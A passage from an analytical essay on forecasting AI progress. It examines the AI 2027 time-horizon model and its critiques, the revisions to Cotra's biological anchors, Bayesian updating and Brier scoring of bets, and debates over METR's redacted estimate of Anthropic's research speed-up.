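| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judged weighting of measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | Lifland: 45%. Jurkovic: 40% | Judgement |
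| How much shorter each one gets | 10% (no interval) | Judgement |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Past price falls, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |

Only the first row is a plain measurement. For most of the other rows, the simulation draws a random value from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, so Lifland's median of ten years is 120 times the lower end, one month, and the upper end, 1,200 years, is 120 times larger again.

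Each run calculates how long the target would take to reach at the 2024 rate of progress. It then steps through time, speeding up progress as AI does more of the research. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates, with a median of August 2027 for Lifland's inputs.

Lifland put more weight on the other method. It starts from the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each gap between that test and real work. One gap is that real projects often lack automatic feedback. To estimate the time this gap adds, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges, used OpenAI's o3-mini to calculate the result, and kept the answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it "seems roughly right". Lifland's median for this gap was 6 months, while forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who used the same method, estimated 18.

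This method gave a median of 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. All three then moved their final forecasts one or two years later to allow for factors outside the model. This is reasonable because, as FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* notes, working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. But the adjustment adds more judgement to the simulation's results.

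### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The most disputed input is the chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10T, however large n is. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a forecast that starts in March 2025 reaches every possible horizon by December 2028. More generally, if each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction a, the limit is T/a.

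The table shows how long it takes to reach various horizons under the model's median inputs, before adjusting for cost or for AI speeding up research. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
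| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of about 80 on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. This difference moves the forecast date by more than two years if the horizon's doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

The algebra is a valid formal argument, but the premise that real horizons follow this curve and the 10% reduction are both judgements. Reaching a ten-year horizon takes 51 months with a 5% reduction and 28 months with a 15% reduction.

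Recent data don't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. The accelerating curve implies an average doubling time of 3.6 months between March 2025 and November 2026, which matches METR's latest figure. But a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would fit just as well, and it is well within the model's interval. By December 2028, the constant rate gives an 80% horizon of about 1,450 hours, while the accelerating curve gives an infinite one.

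### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They gave a fuller answer that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025).

titotal objected first that the model's authors had hardly justified the accelerating curve. They had pointed to METR's shorter doubling time since 2024. titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, because many others also bend upwards. They had also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one day to two days. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

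Another of their arguments, which Lifland withdrew, supported the opposite conclusion. They had taken the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as a sign of acceleration. Suppose one model is released seven months after its training ends, and its successor is released a year later, only one month after its own training ends. The companies finished training them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

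By December, Lifland had a stronger case for acceleration. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and horizons can reach infinity with finite progress only if the doublings get shorter. Lifland also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Lifland therefore thought the original 45% had been too low.

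The argument about infinity holds if such an AI is possible and its measured horizon would be infinite. But Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted that METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats people, so even a superhuman system might have a finite horizon. The argument also does not show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a forecast for the next few years needs both.

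titotal's next objection concerned starting values. The accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the horizon was at the start. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. In the simple calculation for a ten-year target, this change adds 36 doublings but delays the date by only eight months. Lifland's answer was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that much should also lower the chance of acceleration. That is reasonable, but the original simulation contained no such link between the two inputs, so a user had to know about it and make the adjustment by hand.

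The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI research was going well over 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. A bug caused much of this mismatch. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to let the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1, grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the multiplier should be

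1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Their code instead let the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Correcting this delayed the median by about nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this lucky, because they hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing it.

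titotal was less persuasive about RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to past scores with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, and titotal found that a free fit put the ceiling near the current score, as if progress were almost over. Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions already scored 1.0. This is a good use of judgement, since short records can't pin down an S-curve's ceiling. But titotal also found that the simulation used none of these fits. Its dates for matching top human scores were the forecasters' own estimates, and Lifland accepted that the write-up should have made this clearer.

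The team also apologised for a graph they had shared online, which wasn't closely representative of the model's results.

### Whether a flawed model beats a guess

titotal's broader conclusion was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support from theory or data. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the alternative is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that the date is far off.

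The modellers are right that nobody can avoid assumptions, and publishing the code let titotal find a bug, which nobody could have done with an unstated guess. However, these are better reasons to publish the model than to trust its date. A simulation improves on the modellers' intuition only if it can give results they didn't choose, and with this many adjustable inputs they could have produced almost any date. There is some evidence that the modelling influenced them, because Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, partly as a result.

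Readers can also trust a detailed model more than they should. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this part of the critique, but they gave weight to only one kind of accelerating curve in their simulation. Readers could easily assume that the simulation's wide intervals also covered uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

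After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The revised model still supports taking 2027 seriously, but the size of the change shows that the original median deserved little confidence.

### What moved the dates

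The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the model on 31 December 2025. The new version relates time horizons to effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", a system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Milestone | Median or likely date |
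|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland, time-horizon method) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 (same method) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors of the update) |

The table's forecasts are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to achieve than an automated coder, so the last change is larger than it looks.

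New measurements and new judgements both contributed to the change in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. METR's newer data are evidence about the doubling time, but nobody can yet measure the required horizon.

By August, the group said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they explained that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and that people still disagree strongly about acceleration. They added two other ways to set the target, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They preferred the speed-up, which is closer to what they want to predict. Their predicted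 dates hardly changed, but agreement between methods is weak evidence if the same people judge the inputs to all of them.

The November change came from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the update, everyone in the group expected one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

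This was better evidence than another adjustment to the curve, because it concerned the feedback loop the model is supposed to predict. It still depended on judgement. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up, an 80% share would put the AI-driven part between about 1.2 and 2.5 times. Other measures had lagged behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July.

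### The biological-anchors forecast

Enough time has passed since Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report to check some of its inputs against what happened. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could match people, and when developers would have that much. The first estimate was a weighted average of figures based on several comparisons with biology.

One comparison started from the amount of computation in a human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that this implied a model with about 10¹⁵ parameters (GPT-3 has about 10¹¹) that would take about H × 10³⁰ operations to train. H is how long the system has to wait to learn whether an action worked, perhaps a second for a slot machine and ten years for a new company. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the animal brains in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴⁵ operations.

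The forecast's median for human-level AI was in the 2050s. Much of the criticism targeted these comparisons, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, traces most of the error to a single growth rate. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 30% more effective each year. Epoch AI later estimated 200% for the same period, a tripling. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold.

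The simplified calculation in the table shows why this mattered so much. It divides the distance to be covered, which Alexander describes as about 12 powers of ten, by different growth rates. Every row but the last keeps the forecast's growth in actual compute.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years to cover 12 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
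| 1.7-fold (the paper Cotra relied on) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3-fold, with the growth in actual compute also corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's full model would give different dates, but these show which inputs matter. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes nine of the ten excess years. A tenfold error in the compute requirement would move the date by only about two years at the forecast's growth rate, and by one year at the actual rate.

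Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least research. The estimate came mainly from one paper, on how much compute image-recognition programs needed to match a 2012 system. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new tasks than on easy, old ones, so the adjustment went in the wrong direction.

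A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how far the result moves. Cotra let readers do this with an interactive version, yet by early 2026 many forecasters expected dates so early that the forecast had given them less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a reason: the model used single values for key inputs such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed that a complicated model might depend on one or two numbers, and had quoted Cotra's admission about the algorithmic estimate.

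When another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's figures into a later model of the same type, the model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because only the inputs needed correcting, not the structure. But Crox made the correction in 2025, when forecasters already expected earlier dates, so the new result isn't a successful prediction.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, another input might have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, which left little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so other parts of the model did leave room to choose. Nobody can now settle whether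 social pressure shaped the forecast, but forecasters could reduce such suspicions by publishing their reasons for each input before they run the model.

### How other methods compare

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, reviews the main ways of forecasting AGI, and its findings suggest that the methods suit different uses.

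| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | They collect many views on the same question | Answers depend heavily on definitions and wording |
| Prediction markets and crowd forecasts | They show how expectations change | No AGI question has resolved, so nobody knows how accurate they are |
| Models based on compute | Hardware costs and investment can be tracked | Influential models lack independent validation |
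| Extending measured trends | It starts from what systems have done | Benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and questions leak |
| Scenarios | They help people prepare without agreeing on probabilities | A vivid story isn't evidence that its events are likely |

Forecasts can depend heavily on definitions. In one large survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

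Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this consistency strengthens the evidence for those dates. It adds only limited support, because the people behind all three see the same new AI systems and read each other's forecasts. The review recommends that independent groups test the influential models and that planners prepare for a range of outcomes instead of relying on one date.

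### What a model should publish

A model that depends on judgement can still be more than an opinion if other people can find out which judgements produce its result. For that, its authors need to publish:

- a definition of the milestone that doesn't change when the forecast does
- the equations and code, with every input labelled as measured, fitted or judged
- the reasons for each judged input, including how much work went into it
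- the results with other plausible inputs and other plausible curves
- the results of starting the model at an earlier date and comparing it with what followed
- the model's own output, separate from any later adjustment
- a record of revisions and how far each one moved the date

Lifland and Jurkovic published their code, their intervals and the adjustments they made outside the model. In May 2025, Lifland published the effect of each revision. For example, allowing for diminishing returns to research moved the median of the time-horizon method by 13 months, while adding uncertainty about the 10% reduction moved it by only one month.

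That last figure is easy to misread because adding uncertainty in both directions to an input can leave the median almost unchanged, even when the input matters a great deal. The early and late results balance. Readers also need to see the date at each end of the range. For a ten-year target in the simple calculation, moving from a 5% reduction to 15% brings the date forward by almost two years, and moving from no reduction to 10% brings it forward by three. Someone with no view on whether doublings will get shorter should treat these cases as separate forecasts rather than rely on a median that mixes them.

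## Agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence

A forecaster can publish every input to a forecasting model without saying which results would count against it. People who argue about scaling often don't say this either, and then disagree about what a result means. In late 2024, for example, news outlets reported that new base models (models that have only been pretrained) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved disappointingly little. Many people took this to mean that scaling had "hit a wall".

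### What "hitting a wall" could mean

In an online discussion at the time, one participant complained that such phrases covered several very different claims, and listed six. Another participant took the scaling hypothesis to mean that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs, and said how much each of the six claims would count against it.

| Claim | How much it would count against scaling |
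|---|---|
| The reducible loss no longer follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot | Some |
| Loss still follows the line, but performance on tasks doesn't improve | More |
| Performance improves, but so slowly that the money is better spent on something else | More still |
| One of these is true, and synthetic or higher-quality data don't help either | Refutes it |
| Pretrained, reasoning and agentic models all gain nothing worthwhile from scaling up | Refutes it |
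| Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two to three years will succeed well enough to justify the next computing clusters, at about $100 billion | Refutes it |

Some of these ratings are hard to defend. If extra compute brought no improvement on tasks, that would contradict the hypothesis more directly than slow improvement would, so it should count for more. The claim about $100 billion clusters is partly about what investors will pay for, and it could be true even if scaling works. But because the ratings were explicit, other people could dispute them before the next models came out.

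The distinctions turned out to matter. Since late 2024 the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen more than twice as fast as the best scores of models without reasoning. Someone who meant that pretraining alone had become a poor investment may have been right, but anyone who meant that reasoning models would also gain nothing was almost certainly wrong.

The participant who rated the claims also wanted people who say "scaling works" to be equally specific, since asking this only of sceptics would be an isolated demand for rigour. A proponent might mean that loss will keep following its scaling curve, that a larger model trained by the same methods will do better at real jobs, or only that AI will keep improving while companies spend more on it. The last claim could be true even if the first two were false.

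### How far a result should move each side

Once two people have agreed on a test, they can work out how much its result should change their minds. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of happening if the proponent is right and a 40% chance if the sceptic is right. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. To update, each person multiplies their odds by it:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the proponent is right) / P(result if the sceptic is right)

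If the result happens, even odds become 2 to 1 in the proponent's favour, a probability of about 67%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 20/60, so even odds become 3 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. A failure would therefore be stronger evidence than a success in this test.

A result that both sides thought 90% likely has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives neither side a reason to change its view, however impressive it is. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so a new benchmark record is not evidence against their view that AI's effects will come slowly.

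The two people have to agree on how likely each view makes each result, but they can start from different odds. Suppose the sceptic gives the proponent's view a 10% chance and the proponent gives it 90%. After four independent results, each twice as likely if the proponent is right, the sceptic should be at 64% and the proponent at 99%. Four results from the same benchmark wouldn't count as independent, because they could share the same flaw.

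A good test also needs a measure, a date and a probability for every possible outcome. For example, a proponent and a sceptic could forecast how much METR's time horizon on a fixed set of tasks will grow over 12 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by about 10, and doubling every seven months by about 3.3.

| Growth in 12 months | Proponent's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Likelihood ratio |
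|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2-fold | 5% | 30% | 6 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 2-fold to 4-fold | 15% | 40% | 2.7 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 4-fold to 10-fold | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the proponent |
| More than 10-fold | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for the proponent |

Each column has to add up to 100%, so a sceptic who wants to hedge against very fast growth can raise that 10% only by lowering the probability of something else.

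Governments can use the same idea to decide when to change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers would move forecasts earlier. A fair agreement would also include a result that makes planners revise their shorter timelines, such as the time horizon less than doubling in each of two consecutive years.

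### Predictions revised after the result

Suppose the horizon grows 12-fold, and the sceptic then says that the real objection was always about messy work, so fast growth on tidy tasks was to be expected. That may be a sensible view, but the sceptic gave this outcome 10%, and the result still favours the proponent by 4 to 1. If the sceptic could rewrite the forecast afterwards, it would have fitted slow growth just as well, so its fit with fast growth would not support the sceptic's view.

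Proponents can do the same thing. Someone who predicted large gains from bigger pretraining runs shouldn't count gains from reinforcement learning as a success for that prediction. If they revise the claim to say that scaling works through several kinds of training, only later results should count as evidence for it.

People should still change their minds. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier, and it published each version, so readers can compare each one with what happened afterward. A result that was already known can also support a theory, provided nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Cagnetta and colleagues derived scaling exponents from word statistics with no adjustable constants, so the match with measured loss was some evidence for their theory, whether the derivation or the measurement came first.

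### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and twists
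- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
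- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will settle the bet, which may take months. The judges will decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The suggested limit per task is $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks. AI can't win with ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the parties to the bet narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within a limited amount of extra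 reading. In the proposed test, the system must correctly translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 91%. Marcus's side is a good bet at any lower chance, so accepting it shows very little about what Marcus expects, and both bettors warn readers not to infer it. A loss for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence against Brundage's stated confidence. We would learn less about Marcus's judgement if Marcus lost.

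The scoring also makes three tasks especially important. Completing all the others would give AI only seven, so it must also produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or scientific discovery "with little or no human involvement". The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the discovery task look much more achievable than it did in 2024, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much people helped, and reasonable people could disagree about both in 2028.

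The bet has about a year to run. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast doesn't account for progress since then, so it is better evidence of how ambitious the bet looked at the start than of who is ahead now.

### Scoring probability forecasts

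A bet produces one winner and hides how confident each side was. A scoring rule grades the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here it is for the bet, treating Brundage's break-even point as a forecast:

| Forecast that AI will do eight tasks | Score if it does | Score if it doesn't |
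|---|---|---|
| 91% (Brundage's break-even point) | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 17% (Metaculus, January 2025) | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Exaggerating can improve the score on a single question by luck, but it tends to worsen the average over many questions.

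It takes many questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck, and few long-range AI forecasts have resolved. One that has comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Aigazine, the panel's figure for 2030 was 20%.

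The event happened in 2026. The 2030 forecast gave it a 20% chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. The forecast was too slow, but this miss alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, because events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The experts also disagreed widely, and the median doesn't show that some of them expected the event sooner.

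*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Both groups thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July of that year.

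Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, quotes Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. AI 2027 also overestimated progress in 2025. The forecasts here that were too slow concerned mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while Musk's concerned general ability. That fits the gap between AI's progress on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, though a handful of well-known cases can't establish a rule.

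Even a well-run panel's results can be misinterpreted because of how a question is worded. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. Its organisers first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the organisers corrected the report and their announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

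### Evidence the public can't see

Anyone can check whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but only the AI companies know whether AI has automated half of their research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

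METR based part of its conclusion on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for some important analytical choices. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the team wasn't unanimous.

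An outsider should weigh METR's claims separately:

- **Progress has sped up.** This deserves the most confidence, because Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four public measures.
- **The speed has about doubled.** This deserves less. Some reasonable analyses of the same scores show hardly any change.
- **AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.** This deserves the least. The figure is METR's subjective estimate, Anthropic's own staff had no consensus, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

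Readers who distrust a report should give it less weight, but not necessarily none. Suppose a sound investigation would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 4. If there is a 25% chance that the investigation is unsound, and an unsound one would report a doubling half the time whatever the truth, the ratio falls to 0.725/0.275, or about 2.6. At a 50% chance of being unsound, it is still about 1.9.

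METR's record is a reason to keep that discount fairly small. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published either assessment. But an independent evaluator can still judge badly, and METR could see only what Anthropic chose to show it.

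Public summaries can also leave out uncertainty. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the report mildly reassuring, assuming Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

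### What disclosure would help

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sets a sensible standard. Outsiders will usually have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on hard scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, adds that this also lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. The Anthropic assessment falls short of this standard, as METR accepted when it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

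In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justified secrecy on the grounds that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and said that evaluators would share evidence and conclusions instead. It said that it redacted METR's report a few weeks later to avoid speeding up other developers. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

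A confidential copy would help only if the committee had expert advisers and could announce whether they agreed with METR. Other measures could raise the weight of the findings without giving competitors much:

- METR could state which way each redacted item pointed and how far it moved the estimate. It has already published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.
- A second team could study the same evidence and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's.
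- Anthropic could explain its reasoning even where the data stay secret, and let a third party survey its staff, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends. The questions would need care. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.
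- Anthropic could promise to release the redacted material after a fixed delay, once it no longer helps competitors.

METR could also use the redacted evidence to make public forecasts, for example of how Anthropic's next models will score on a named benchmark by a named date. Anyone could then compare METR's Brier scores with those of forecasters who had only public data. If the redacted evidence is as informative as METR believes, METR should have better Brier scores.
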